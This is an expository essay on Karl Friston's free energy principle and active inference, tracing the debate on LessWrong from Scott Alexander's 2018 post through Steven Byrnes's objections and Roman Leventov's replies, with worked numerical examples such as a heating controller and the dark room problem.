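# Does the free energy principle explain agency? The debate on LessWrong

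## What the free energy principle and active inference say

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim about systems that persist. Its author, Karl Friston, is a neuroscientist at University College London who first became known for statistical methods in brain imaging. He also works at VERSES, an AI company in Los Angeles. Friston introduced the principle about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain and later extended it to any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. The wider principle is that any such system can be described as minimising a quantity called free energy. Active inference, which grew out of this work, is a theory of behaviour in which an agent holds beliefs about what it will observe and acts to make them true.

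Much of the argument over what these ideas explain has taken place on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Researchers there want a theory of agency because they need to know what would count as a goal in a neural network before they can argue that a powerful system will not acquire dangerous goals, or identify its goals from its internal workings. Research that seeks exact definitions of agents, goals and beliefs for these purposes is called agent foundations. Friston's programme is meant to provide something similar. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, presents active inference as an account of why agency must exist in a physical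 world like ours.

### Free energy and surprise

The mathematics starts from a generative model, a probability model of how the hidden state of the world, s, produces an observation, o. The model consists of a prior p(s), the probability of each state before any observation, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation in a given state. Their product is the joint probability p(o,s). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior p(s|o) = p(o,s)/p(o), the belief an agent should hold after observing o.

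The difficulty lies in the denominator. To find p(o) one must sum over every state that could have produced the observation, and the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of features that make up a state, as Yuan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025). The usual way round this is to pick a simpler distribution q(s) and adjust it until it lies as close as possible to the posterior. Variational free energy is the score that guides the adjustment:

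F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here E_q stands for the average over states, weighted by q. Computing F does not require p(o). But p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), and substituting that product splits the expression into two parts:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the exact posterior, written D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The second part, −ln p(o), is the surprise, a technical term for the negative logarithm of the probability that the generative model assigns to the observation. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an elephant in an office, which has high surprise because any sensible model of offices assigns it a tiny probability. Since the divergence cannot be negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise, and the two are equal when q matches the exact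 posterior.

"Belief" is also a technical word here and means only the distribution q. The name "free energy" came from physics by way of machine learning, but variational free energy is not the free energy of statistical mechanics, as Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) point out in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*.

### A warm room

Suppose a heating controller has a generative model in which the room is warm with probability 0.8. Its sensor reads "warm" with probability 0.9 in a warm room and 0.2 in a cold one. The sensor now reads "cold".

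Under the model, a cold reading has probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, so its surprise is −ln 0.24, or 1.43 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the controller ignores the reading and keeps its prior belief, its free energy is 1.89 nats. The extra 0.46 nats is the divergence of that belief from the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a warm room is 0.08/0.24, or one third. If the controller adopts this as its belief, the divergence falls to zero and free energy falls to 1.43 nats.

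Revising the belief further can't lower free energy, but a different observation can. The controller turns on the heater, waits until the sensor reads "warm", and updates its belief again. The model assigns a warm reading a probability of 0.76, so free energy drops to 0.27.

| Reading and belief | Probability of "room is warm" in q | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold", prior kept as the belief | 0.80 | 1.43 | 0.46 | 1.89 |
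| "Cold", belief updated | 0.33 | 1.43 | 0 | 1.43 |
| "Warm" after heating, belief updated | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

This calculation doesn't include a desired temperature. The prior of 0.8 plays that role by making warm readings less surprising than cold ones. With a prior of 0.2, the surprise would be 1.08 nats for a warm reading and 0.42 for a cold one, so the same rule would keep the heater off.

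The prior can act as a goal, however, only if it stays fixed. In ordinary Bayesian learning each posterior becomes the next prior, and Yuan and colleagues update this way in an example in which a player revises an opinion of an opponent from round to round. A controller that did the same would go into the next reading with a prior of one third. Free energy would then be 0.57 nats after a cold reading and 0.84 after a warm one, so heating the room would raise it. Active inference models therefore commonly represent the agent's preferences as a separate distribution over observations, p(o|C), where C stands for those preferences.

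This assumes that the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its prior probability, a postulate that Gershman (2019) spells out in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* The postulate looks odd at first, since many probable things are unpleasant. The usual justification is that ancestors who spent much of their time in harmful states left fewer descendants, so later generations inherited an expectation of being in good states.

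An ordinary thermostat would also warm the room, using feedback control to correct a measured quantity whenever it departs from a set point. The controller in the example differs from a simple thermostat because it weighs an unreliable reading against a prior. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues trace their approach to the cybernetics of the 1940s, where feedback and homeostasis originated as general design principles. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. RL represents preferences in an external reward function, whereas active inference includes them in the generative model.

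### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived. An agent deciding whether to turn on the heater has to compare observations that it has not yet made. For this, active inference uses expected free energy, G, which scores a plan π (a "policy" in the literature). *EcoNet* (2025), an application of active inference to household energy use, gives it in this form:

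G(π) = D[q(o|π) ‖ p(o|C)] + E_q(s|π)[H(p(o|s))]

The agent favours the plan with the lowest G. The first term is risk, the divergence of the observations the agent predicts under the plan from the observations it prefers. The second term is ambiguity, the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world, averaged over the states it expects the plan to bring about. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A plan has high ambiguity when it leads to states where observations reveal little. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues give the example of turning on the lights in a dark room to reduce ambiguity.

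Suppose the heating controller from the earlier example prefers the readings that its 0.8 prior implies, "warm" with probability 0.76 and "cold" with probability 0.24, and that the heater is certain to warm the room. After the first cold reading, heating has a risk of 0.065 and an ambiguity of 0.325, for a total of 0.390. Leaving the heater off, in a room that is probably cold and will stay as it is, has a risk of 0.243 and an ambiguity of 0.442, for a total of 0.685. The controller therefore turns the heater on. Part of heating's advantage comes from the sensor erring less often in a warm room, not from the preference for warm readings. Risk measures the mismatch with the whole preferred distribution, not the distance from a single best outcome, so heating still carries some risk because it would produce warm readings 90% of the time instead of the preferred 76%.

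G can also be written as minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states, minus the expected log probability of its observations under its preferences. This form makes it easier to see why an agent might explore, since it may choose a plan either to bring about preferred outcomes or to resolve uncertainty. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, treat this as a main difference from model-free RL, which learns without a model of the world. The value of information depends on what the agent currently believes, so no fixed function of the state of the world can capture it.

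Definitions of expected free energy (G) vary. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) sets out four formulations, one of which measures risk over hidden states instead of observations. Variational free energy (F) is an upper bound on surprise, but the 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues points out that G is not a bound, so G is not simply F applied to the future.

### The Markov blanket

The example took for granted where the controller ends and the room begins. A principle about everything that persists needs a general definition of that boundary, and Friston borrows one from statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside it statistically independent of what is outside. In symbols, with μ for internal states, η for external states and b for the blanket:

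p(μ,η|b) = p(μ|b) p(η|b)

Someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside.

Friston and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. External states directly affect the sensory states but not the active states, and internal states directly affect the active states but not the sensory states. For a single-celled organism, they place the internal states within the cell, the sensory states at its surface membrane and the active states in the actin filaments that move the cell, just beneath the membrane. In the heating example, the controller's stored belief is internal, the sensor reading is sensory, the heater switch is active and the room temperature is external. Inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. Without conditioning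 on the blanket, they are usually correlated, so an observer can treat the inside as carrying information about the outside.

The principle comes from adding the assumption that the system tends to return to a set of characteristic states. Each sensory state then has a most likely internal state, which can be treated as representing a probability distribution over external states. Using this interpretation, Friston and colleagues derive equations in which the most likely path of internal and active states combines descent along the gradient of free energy with a circulating motion that leaves free energy unchanged. The system behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states and acting on the result.

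In the warm room, the controller used the generative model, but in this derivation the model is the long-run probability distribution over the states of the system and its surroundings, and the system need not store it anywhere. A surprising state is one in which such a system is rarely found. Schwarz illustrates this in *The lure of free energy* with body temperature: people who get unusually cold shiver, put on more clothes or turn up the heating, which brings their temperature back to the range usual for people.

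Biehl, Pollock and Kanai showed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) that published definitions of the blanket are not all equivalent. LessWrong users separately disputed whether blankets can be used to identify agents.

### Principle, theory of behaviour and brain hypothesis

People often confuse three claims that share this vocabulary. The most general is the free energy principle. De Vries (2026) writes in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that systems that maintain their structure and function can be described, "under suitable assumptions", as if they minimise variational free energy. Friston and colleagues compare the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in mechanics, which a physicist can use to work out the path of a particular throw, but not to learn how to throw a ball. They write that the free energy principle, as a mathematical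 statement, is not falsifiable, and they call it "(almost) tautological", a description that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later used as an objection.

Active inference is a theory of behaviour and a stronger claim than the free energy principle. Under active inference, an agent has a particular generative model and chooses actions by their expected free energy. Writing down such a model for a person or an animal in a given task yields predictions that an experiment can contradict. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, makes the same distinction, treating the principle as a mathematical construct and active inference as a falsifiable theory of a process. Whether the theory follows from the principle is disputed, and the defence of the framework by Roman Leventov, another LessWrong writer, depends partly on the answer.

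The brain hypothesis holds that the cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference, and it comes in weaker and stronger versions. Schwarz separates the modest proposal that perception somehow approximates Bayes' rule from the proposal that it does so by the variational method rather than, say, random sampling. Predictive coding is more specific still. It proposes that feedback pathways in the brain carry predictions and feedforward pathways carry the errors in those predictions. Friston and co-workers derived predictive coding from free energy minimisation, but according to Gershman the derivation also needs a generative model arranged in levels, beliefs that factorise into independent Gaussian parts, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and minimisation by gradient descent. Evidence for predictive coding in the visual cortex therefore bears on those assumptions too, and a brain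 that didn't use predictive coding could still satisfy the general principle.

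## Scott Alexander's 2018 post and the first replies

In March 2018 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's best-known writers, published a post about the free energy principle on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He hoped eventually to understand Friston's account of depression, but he could not follow the underlying papers. He quoted a Columbia University researcher who had led a journal club of fifteen brain-imaging scientists, which spent an hour and a half on Friston's 2010 review and failed to understand it. The post also appeared on LessWrong, where readers wrote the most technical replies.

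### Four meanings of "free energy"

Alexander blamed part of the confusion on the use of one term for several ideas. Two of these ideas are versions of a hypothesis about the brain. The stronger version is that the brain runs the variational algorithm, and the weaker is only that it approximates Bayes' rule by some method.

Alexander found a much bolder claim in an interview with Friston, who said that people act to resolve uncertainty. A neuroscientist told him he had understood correctly and that reducing uncertainty was meant to be the only basic drive. Alexander saw some link between curiosity and other drives, since people often say they are attracted to someone mysterious. But he asked why people care so much more about what a relationship with a particular person would be like than about what the middle letter of the Bible is.

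The formula for expected free energy does not explain this by itself, because its information term measures only the amount of information, in nats. An unknown letter can carry up to ln 26, or about 3.3 nats, while the answer to a yes-or-no question about a possible partner carries at most 0.69. A defender could reply that the agent's generative model includes the partner and omits the letter, or that preferences make the difference. Either way, the drive to reduce uncertainty no longer explains which questions people care about.

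Alexander read the remaining use, the free energy principle itself, as a formal account of homeostasis, in which a living body keeps to a tiny region of the possible combinations of temperature and heart rate. Friston's example is the woodlice he watched as a child, which seemed to be looking for shelter but were only moving faster in the sun and slower in the shade. Alexander took this as a way to describe goal-directed behaviour without assuming a goal.

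Alexander tentatively concluded that the principle tries to unify perception, cognition, action and homeostasis as four ways of doing the same thing. Perception and cognition change an organism's models to match the world, while action and homeostasis change the world and the body to match the models. He could not tell whether this was useful or only a way of looking at things.

### The pizza objection

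The post's main criticism of this account of action is a long quotation from Schwarz. Suppose someone's internal model assigns a high probability to eating pizza, but they sense no pizza. They can remove the mismatch by revising the model or by grabbing a slice. Schwarz calls this explanation of action "clearly nuts", because people reach for pizza precisely when they know they are not yet eating it.

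He sees two problems. First, people's false predictions would have to be mostly about pleasant and healthy things, which would be a miraculous coincidence unless a separate source of goals produced them. Second, someone who believed the pizza was already in their mouth could hardly plan to move an arm towards the plate.

Schwarz then offers a repair that uses two probability functions, one for beliefs about the present and one for goals. The agent gets the goal function by conditioning its current beliefs on success, which gives high probability to an outstretched arm and the feel of pizza in the fingers. It then chooses the act that will bring its beliefs closest to the goal function. Active inference models that give preferences their own distribution have much the same structure. Schwarz finds the repaired version plausible but far less revolutionary, since perception and action now minimise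 different quantities and the explanation again includes goals.

The repair does not explain where the goal function comes from. As Schwarz reads him, Friston ultimately ties it to the states in which organisms of a given type are usually found. Schwarz objects that typical states and desirable states often differ. Many insects have thousands of offspring, almost all of which die very young, but insects do not try to die young. Animals also seek mating, even though it can be extremely rare. One could answer by counting only the states of ancestors that reproduced, but then reproductive success would determine the goals.

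Some readers of the blog thought Schwarz had the timing wrong and the relevant prediction is "I am about to eat". Another reader replied that if someone has decided to get up and fetch the pizza, the decision already explains the action, so the prediction adds nothing.

### The dark room problem

Alexander also noticed that many explanations switch between maximising a model's accuracy and minimising surprise. An agent that wants an accurate model should explore, but one that wants to avoid surprise could apparently sit in a dark, silent room and correctly predict darkness and silence until it died. Critics call this the dark room problem.

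Friston had answered the dark-room problem in a 2012 dialogue by Thornton, Friston and Clark. Surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01. The signal in a dark room never varies, so its entropy is zero, but each dark moment has a surprise of 4.6 nats under the model, so the agent should leave. Cave animals stay in the dark because their models give it a higher probability.

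This shows that minimising surprise need not lead to a dark room, provided the model stays fixed, like the heating controller's prior. An agent that learned from experience might have met one dark moment in its first hundred. After 900 more dark moments, it would put the probability of darkness at 0.90, and its surprise at darkness would have fallen to 0.10 nats. One LessWrong commenter found the same issue in Friston's simulation of a car climbing out of a valley. Friston first let the car learn a successful trajectory by perception alone, then switched off perceptual learning so that only action could reduce the error.

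Eli Sennesh, then a doctoral student in a laboratory close to Friston's field, suggested that the predictions that stay fixed might be those about the state of the body. In his account, these are the predictions that matter to the motor system, and experience can revise them only slightly. In a dark room the eyes and ears register little surprise, but hunger and thirst soon produce a great deal. Sennesh acknowledged that one could also interpret these bodily signals as reinforcement, which brings the explanation close to reinforcement learning.

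Sun and Firestone object in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger is predictable, since a person lying in the dark can foresee getting steadily hungrier. Sennesh's answer still works if the body's fixed expectation of being fed is separate from the person's forecast of hunger. But separating them is the same as Schwarz's fix, which uses one function for what will happen and another for what should happen.

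A second thought experiment is harder to answer. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the room so that it meets every bodily need. An agent with only bodily predictions should stay there forever, but they doubt that people would. Hunger strikers pose the opposite problem, because they act against a bodily prediction that was supposed to be fixed.

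Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that people also hold optimistic predictions learned from parents, peers and habit. They say each prediction has a precision, roughly how confidently it is held, and that a hunger striker's ideological expectation temporarily has more precision than the bodily one. They cite placebo experiments in which relief varied with how confidently subjects expected it, so researchers can manipulate precision in at least one setting. But they offer no measurement of precision for the hunger striker, and without one their explanation can fit whether the person fasts or eats. Sun and Firestone add that a prediction counts as optimistic only relative to what someone wants. An ascetic might look forward to a day alone, and someone else to a feast.

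The other defence relies on curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), argue that an agent minimising expected free energy over a long period will leave the room to gather information, even if its prediction errors rise at first. This gives the agent a reason to leave even the room with the drip, as long as there is something left to learn. The argument works less well for Sun and Firestone's example of a terminally ill person who takes a long-postponed trip, since that person has little time left to use better predictions.

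Alexander returned to the subject in 2021 in *jhanas and the dark room problem*, a post on his next blog, Astral Codex Ten. He treats bodily set points as the usual solution, then passes on a suggestion from Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who writes about meditation, that sitting quietly in a dark room is wonderful for anyone who can concentrate hard enough. Jhanas are states of bliss that Buddhist meditators report when they shut out almost all stimuli. The evidence is testimony from a few practised meditators, and it doesn't explain why other people don't stay in dark rooms.

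### Utilities as probabilities

If a probability function is to represent goals, it has to be possible to translate ordinary preferences into one. Alexander asked what distribution would correspond to "maximise paperclips", and how it would treat worlds with 5, 10 or 200 of them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered with a formula:

P(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z

Here w is a possible world, U(w) is its utility, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an agent that mildly wants paperclips, each extra paperclip might make a world 10% more probable, so a world with ten would be 1.6 times as probable as a world with five. For an agent that wants them badly, each might double the probability, and the ratio would be 32. (Z must be finite, so the formula fails if the possible number of paperclips has no limit.)

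Taking logarithms gives ln P(w) = U(w) − ln Z, which is the postulate Gershman spelled out, up to a constant. Since ln Z is the same for every world, the action with the highest expected log-probability also has the highest expected utility.

A commenter, vV_Vv, objected that the two could favour different actions. Suppose an agent slightly prefers state 0 to state 1. Action A produces state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B with probability 0.5. Expected utility favours action A, but vV_Vv's calculation favoured action B because it averaged over the goal distribution instead of over each action's outcomes. Averaging over the outcomes favours action A, as vV_Vv acknowledged, so Christiano's identity holds. But the example is a problem for a different rule, minimising the divergence of predicted outcomes from the goal distribution. The risk term in expected free energy is a divergence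 of this kind.

If state 0 has a utility of 1 and state 1 a utility of 0, the goal distribution gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

| | Action A | Action B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.99 | 0.50 | A |
| Expected log-probability (nats) | −0.32 | −0.81 | A |
| Divergence from goal distribution (nats) | 0.27 | 0.12 | B |
| Divergence after multiplying U by 10 (nats) | 0.04 | 4.31 | A |

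As in the heating example, divergence measures the mismatch with the whole distribution, so an agent that could choose any probability for state 0 would choose 0.73 rather than 1. Another LessWrong commenter illustrated why this is odd with the example of someone who values apples at three and oranges at one. That person wants only apples, not a mix of 75% apples and 25% oranges.

The two rules differ by the entropy of the outcomes. Divergence is the negative expected log-probability minus this entropy, which is 0.06 nats for action A and 0.69 for action B, so unpredictability lowers action B's divergence much more. If observations reveal the state exactly, ambiguity is zero and expected free energy equals this divergence, so an active inference agent with these preferences would choose action B. When expected free energy is written with an information gain term, the same 0.69 nats count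 as information, although the agent learns only the result of a coin toss it chose to make.

Multiplying U by 10 makes the gap in expected utility ten times larger but does not change the entropies. The goal distribution now gives state 0 a probability of more than 0.9999, and action A scores much better. The preferred action switches to A when the utility of state 0 passes about 1.3. In standard utility theory U and 10U express the same preferences, so the translation needs a number that cannot be determined from the preferences. Christiano agreed, saying that behaviour depends on preferences plus a "temperature", and that his formulation favoured actions with high entropy. He suggested instead weighting each course of action by the exponential of its expected utility, which he admitted was less elegant. In the example, that rule would choose action A 62% of the time with U and more than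 99% of the time with 10U.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) worked out the general case in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*. They distinguish an evidence objective, which maximises expected log-probability, from a divergence objective, which matches the desired distribution. The two differ by the entropy term and coincide when the desired distribution is very sharply peaked. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option on about a tenth of trials, while a reward maximiser would never choose it. They propose that matching explains this known quirk. But the explanation requires a desired distribution with the same 90:10 split, and a stronger preference for reward would make the quirk disappear.

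### Two ways to minimise prediction error

Christiano also pointed out that planning and inference can use the same algorithms. A program that searches for hidden causes that make the data probable can also search for actions that make success probable, because the factor exp(U) enters the calculation the way evidence does. AI researchers already used this connection, which he thought was "a bit deeper than it sounds but not that deep".

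He then separated two procedures that people describe as minimising prediction error. In algorithm A, the agent turns its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts its beliefs to reduce prediction error, and acts as it believes it will act. This gives the same result as forming accurate beliefs and then acting to get what one wants, so algorithm A is only a way of implementing ordinary goal pursuit. In algorithm B, the agent plans its actions to keep future prediction error low. It might read a textbook or lock itself in a dark room.

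Christiano thought Friston meant algorithm B and doubted that people work that way, though he said he was judging from how people behave, not from knowledge of the field. He also warned that evidence for algorithm A is not evidence for algorithm B. For instance, an experiment showing that the brain encodes an intended movement as a prediction would support only algorithm A.

An agent that minimises expected free energy plans over future observations, as in algorithm B, but compares them with a distribution that encodes its preferences, as in algorithm A. Removing the information term leaves an objective that Christiano's formula turns into ordinary expected-utility planning. Active inference's distinctive claim about behaviour therefore comes from the information term, and researchers can test whether that term helps.

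### The search for a worked example

Another commenter, jamii, had tried to make such a comparison. After questioning Friston at a guest lecture, jamii spent several days trying to apply the theory to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of reward. Jamii said the papers contained few concrete examples, often skipped important steps in the mathematics, and did not all implement the same model. Jamii was leaning towards "the emperor has no clothes", but offered to reconsider if someone produced working code for a standard problem. Sennesh saw the principle as a language for writing models, comparable to supervised learning in general rather than to a particular neural network.

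Marković, Stojić and colleagues later supplied the missing example in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021). They compared active inference with two leading bandit algorithms, Bayesian upper confidence bound and optimistic Thompson sampling, on problems with 10 to 80 options. The best option gave a reward 55 to 70 percent of the time, and every other option did so half the time. The algorithms all learned from outcomes in the same way, so any difference in performance came from how they chose options.

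Active inference did substantially better than both rivals when the best option switched at random, but it did not perform efficiently in the long run when the best option never changed. The results answer jamii's complaint that nobody had solved even a well-understood problem with the theory. They also suggest that the information term is useful when the world keeps changing, which is a weaker claim than that it underlies all motivation.

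### The orthogonality question

Alexander ended his post by asking researchers in machine ethics whether the free energy principle, if correct, would refute the orthogonality thesis. That thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He wondered whether every working mind might have to start by reducing uncertainty, so that even in an AI built to maximise paperclips, the paperclip goal would be a hack added on later.

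Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered that it would not. Free energy can account for someone throwing a punch or holding back, and for building paperclips or not building them. He did not think this made the idea empty, since weather forecasting also predicts sun on some days and snow on others. But a forecast needs inputs such as pressure and wind speed, and a free energy explanation likewise needs inputs before it can predict a particular action. Armstrong saw no reason why those inputs could not include motivations and preferences.

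Christiano's formula supports this answer, because the goal distribution can encode a preference for paperclips as easily as one for warmth. Alexander's suspicion is partly right, since an agent that minimises divergence will give up some expected paperclips for more varied outcomes if its preference is weak, as the choice of action B shows. But a designer can make that loss as small as they like by scaling up the utilities, so the principle does not rule out a dedicated paperclip maximiser.

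## Steven Byrnes's objections and the replies

Steven Byrnes complained in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that a principle that can accommodate any goal may also fit any brain. Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies the brain's algorithms to learn what they imply about safe AI. He has revised the post three times. In May 2023 he listed the books he had mainly relied on, in December 2024 he added an objection about wanting and expecting, and in June 2026 he tightened a thought experiment about a lizard and explained more fully what he means by prediction. Roman Leventov answered the original version point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), and the two argued further in the comments.

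Byrnes objects to the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He accepts some related ideas about the cortex. He thinks that the cortex, working with the thalamus, has a generative model that predicts sensory input and learns from its errors, so someone who sees a ball fail to bounce will expect it not to bounce next time. He also thinks the cortex interprets its input in a loosely Bayesian way, and that its model includes the person's own actions, so someone about to stand up predicts that their head will move. He doesn't object if a neuroscientist's calculations about the cortex include a variational free energy term, because such a hypothesis could turn out to be false.

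### Noether's theorem or trivia

Friston had called the principle "(almost) tautological", but Byrnes does not treat that as a refutation, since every proved theorem follows from its premises. He reads the premises as roughly that a thing holds together and keeps itself in a stable state. Anyone who prefers to reason directly from those premises can ignore the principle, so it is worth using only if it helps.

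Byrnes compares the free energy principle with two other kinds of mathematical truth, Noether's theorem and pointless trivia. Noether's theorem links symmetries in the laws of physics to conservation laws. A physicist could prove without it that a molecule drifting alone in space keeps its angular momentum, but that would be no easier than proving the whole theorem and then applying it. The theorem therefore keeps coming up even when people try to avoid it, whereas pointless trivia never comes up unless somebody raises it. Byrnes groups the free energy principle with the trivia because every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it.

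He also suggests testing claims that the principle implies organisms do something by imagining the simplest thing that stays intact without doing it. Writers on the principle often say that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. Byrnes imagines an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings and has no machinery for learning. The principle applies to this organism too, so it cannot imply learning.

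One commenter parodied Byrnes's argument by replacing the free energy principle with Hamiltonian mechanics, a reformulation of classical mechanics in terms of positions and momenta. The commenter wrote that it too is nearly a tautology, applies to atoms and stars alike, and lumps together two things that seem quite different. Byrnes replied that a friend who refused to learn Hamiltonian mechanics would have trouble with almost any problem in quantum mechanics. He agreed that it makes some aspects of a system more confusing and others much easier, but said that in his experience the free energy principle only makes things more confusing. He added that nobody would say stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics", whereas people do derive specific facts about organisms from the free energy principle.

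The parody fairly shows that generality alone doesn't make a principle bad. It doesn't refute Byrnes's judgement of the free energy principle's usefulness, though that judgement rests largely on his own experience. Leventov uses the comparison with Noether's theorem to defend the principle, quoting a 2023 paper by Ramstead and colleagues that describes both as mathematical structures from which scientists derive testable theories. Another reader thought the comparison too generous, because textbooks state and prove Noether's theorem, while this reader had searched Friston's papers for an equivalent and found none. Biehl and colleagues found that published definitions of the Markov blanket differ, which gives that complaint some support.

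*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a preprint, goes further than Byrnes and calls the principle "fundamentally unscientific" because it evades falsification. This objection is weaker than his, since people can reasonably expect a piece of mathematics to be useful but not to be falsifiable.

### Bacteria and brains

The principle applies equally to people and to bacteria, which have no brains, so Byrnes doubts that it is a good place to start on questions such as how human curiosity works or why neurons in one part of the cortex send signals to the midbrain. A reader objected that the laws of physics also apply to everything. Byrnes granted that his remark was "a bit of a cheap shot" but thought the cases differed, because the laws of physics tightly constrain what happens next from a given starting state, while staying alive is compatible with either turning on the light in a dark room or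 leaving it off.

Leventov answers that the principle is useful because it is general. Nobody knew at the time whether the first artificial general intelligence would be an RL agent, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) or a swarm of simpler systems. An alignment strategy meant to work for any design needs a vocabulary that does not depend on the design.

This is a different use of the principle from the one Byrnes was criticising, and it requires generality. Generality isn't enough, though, because safety researchers need to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, and they can't do that with a description that fits every persisting system unless they add further assumptions. Leventov names two assumptions that active inference adds, that the agent has beliefs about the future and that it chooses actions by their expected free energy. He also agrees with Byrnes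 that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the principle to active inference.

### The thermostat quiz

In a simple thermostat, a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater at a set point. Someone using active inference could say that the system "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the coil is sticky, if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, or if the heater can turn on only once an hour.

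These questions are easy for anyone thinking in terms of feedback control. A sticky coil switches late in both directions, so the temperature swings more widely. With an AND gate, both thermostats must call for heat, so the lower set point governs. With an OR gate, the higher one does. If the heater has to wait for its next permitted start, the room keeps cooling below the set point. None of these answers follows from saying that the system predicts a constant temperature. A modeller could build the sticky coil or the gate into a generative model, but only after working out what it does.

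Leventov first replied that control theory suits engineered machines but is very incomplete for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Byrnes answered that he wasn't proposing control theory as a theory of everything. He gave the example of leptin, a hormone released by fat cells that quietens neurons in the hypothalamus that promote eating, so the animal eats less and puts on less fat. He would call that circuit feedback control because that is how it works, and he would call another part of the brain reinforcement learning if it ran a reinforcement learning algorithm. He feels no more need for one theory of the brain than for one covering both the shoulder joint and the kidney. Leventov objected that someone still has to predict what the whole person will do, and that a researcher who studies the parts separately ends up combining them by intuition.

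When Byrnes pressed him about the literal thermostat, Leventov agreed that an active inference description would be unhelpful, but he would not call it incorrect. He regards active inference as a generalisation of feedback control, so to him a thermostat is an active inference agent in the way that every group is a semigroup. In algebra, a semigroup is a set with an associative operation, and a group also has an identity element and an inverse for every element. The analogy supports Leventov's point about correctness, but it also helps Byrnes, because someone who knows only the more general description can prove less. For example, ab = ac implies b = c in every group, but not in every semigroup.

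Byrnes has a related worry that using the word "prediction" for both explicit and implicit prediction obscures what is special about the cortex, which can build complex models of the world and consult them to plan. A weather-forecasting supercomputer predicts explicitly. It produces a signal now that should match a different signal later, and its makers revise the model when the two disagree. In the June 2026 version, he adds that the match must not come from "cheating" by interfering with the outcome. A thermostat predicts only implicitly, and it works entirely by interfering with the outcome.

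Leventov complained that the post did not define these terms. He suspected that they were tied to an old philosophical dispute about whether minds need internal representations, on which he had no opinion. But even before its 2026 revision, the post briefly defined explicit prediction. Friston points out in *The Physics of 'As If'* that the basic papers on the principle are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". A careful reader can therefore find the distinction in those papers, which is roughly what Byrnes meant by calling it fine print.

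### The lizard and the limiting case

Byrnes made the same argument about RL using the example of a cold-blooded lizard that moves to warm spots when cold and to cool spots when hot. In the original post he supposed "for the sake of argument" that an RL algorithm in its brain produced this behaviour. Leventov replied that imposing an RL algorithm on the lizard is no more justified than imposing active inference, and that scientists should find out which predicts its behaviour better. He preferred active inference as the more general theory, citing a 2022 paper by Barp and colleagues which he said shows that active inference contains RL as a limiting case, but not vice versa.

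The formula for expected free energy makes the claim plausible. When observations reveal the state exactly, as in the earlier choice between actions A and B, it reduces to:

G(π) = −E_q(o|π)[ln p(o|C)] − H(q(o|π))

If ln p(o|C) is the reward, an agent that minimises G maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its outcomes. Maximum-entropy RL also adds an entropy bonus to the reward, but it normally uses the entropy of the agent's actions. The two entropies are equal only when each action leads with certainty to a different outcome. Removing the entropy bonus gives ordinary RL. Leventov states the conditions more abstractly, requiring that the system's internal dynamics follow their most likely path exactly and that its observations have no random fluctuations.

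A result of this kind relates two agents' objectives but does not identify the algorithm either one uses. Many algorithms can pursue the same reward while learning at different speeds and failing in different ways. Byrnes's answer depends on this. He asked Leventov to imagine opening the lizard's brain and finding every step of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. One group of neurons would compute the divergence between the old and new behaviour, and another would raise the penalty when that divergence grew too large. RL would then correctly describe the mechanism in this lizard's brain, rather than being an interpretation imposed on it.

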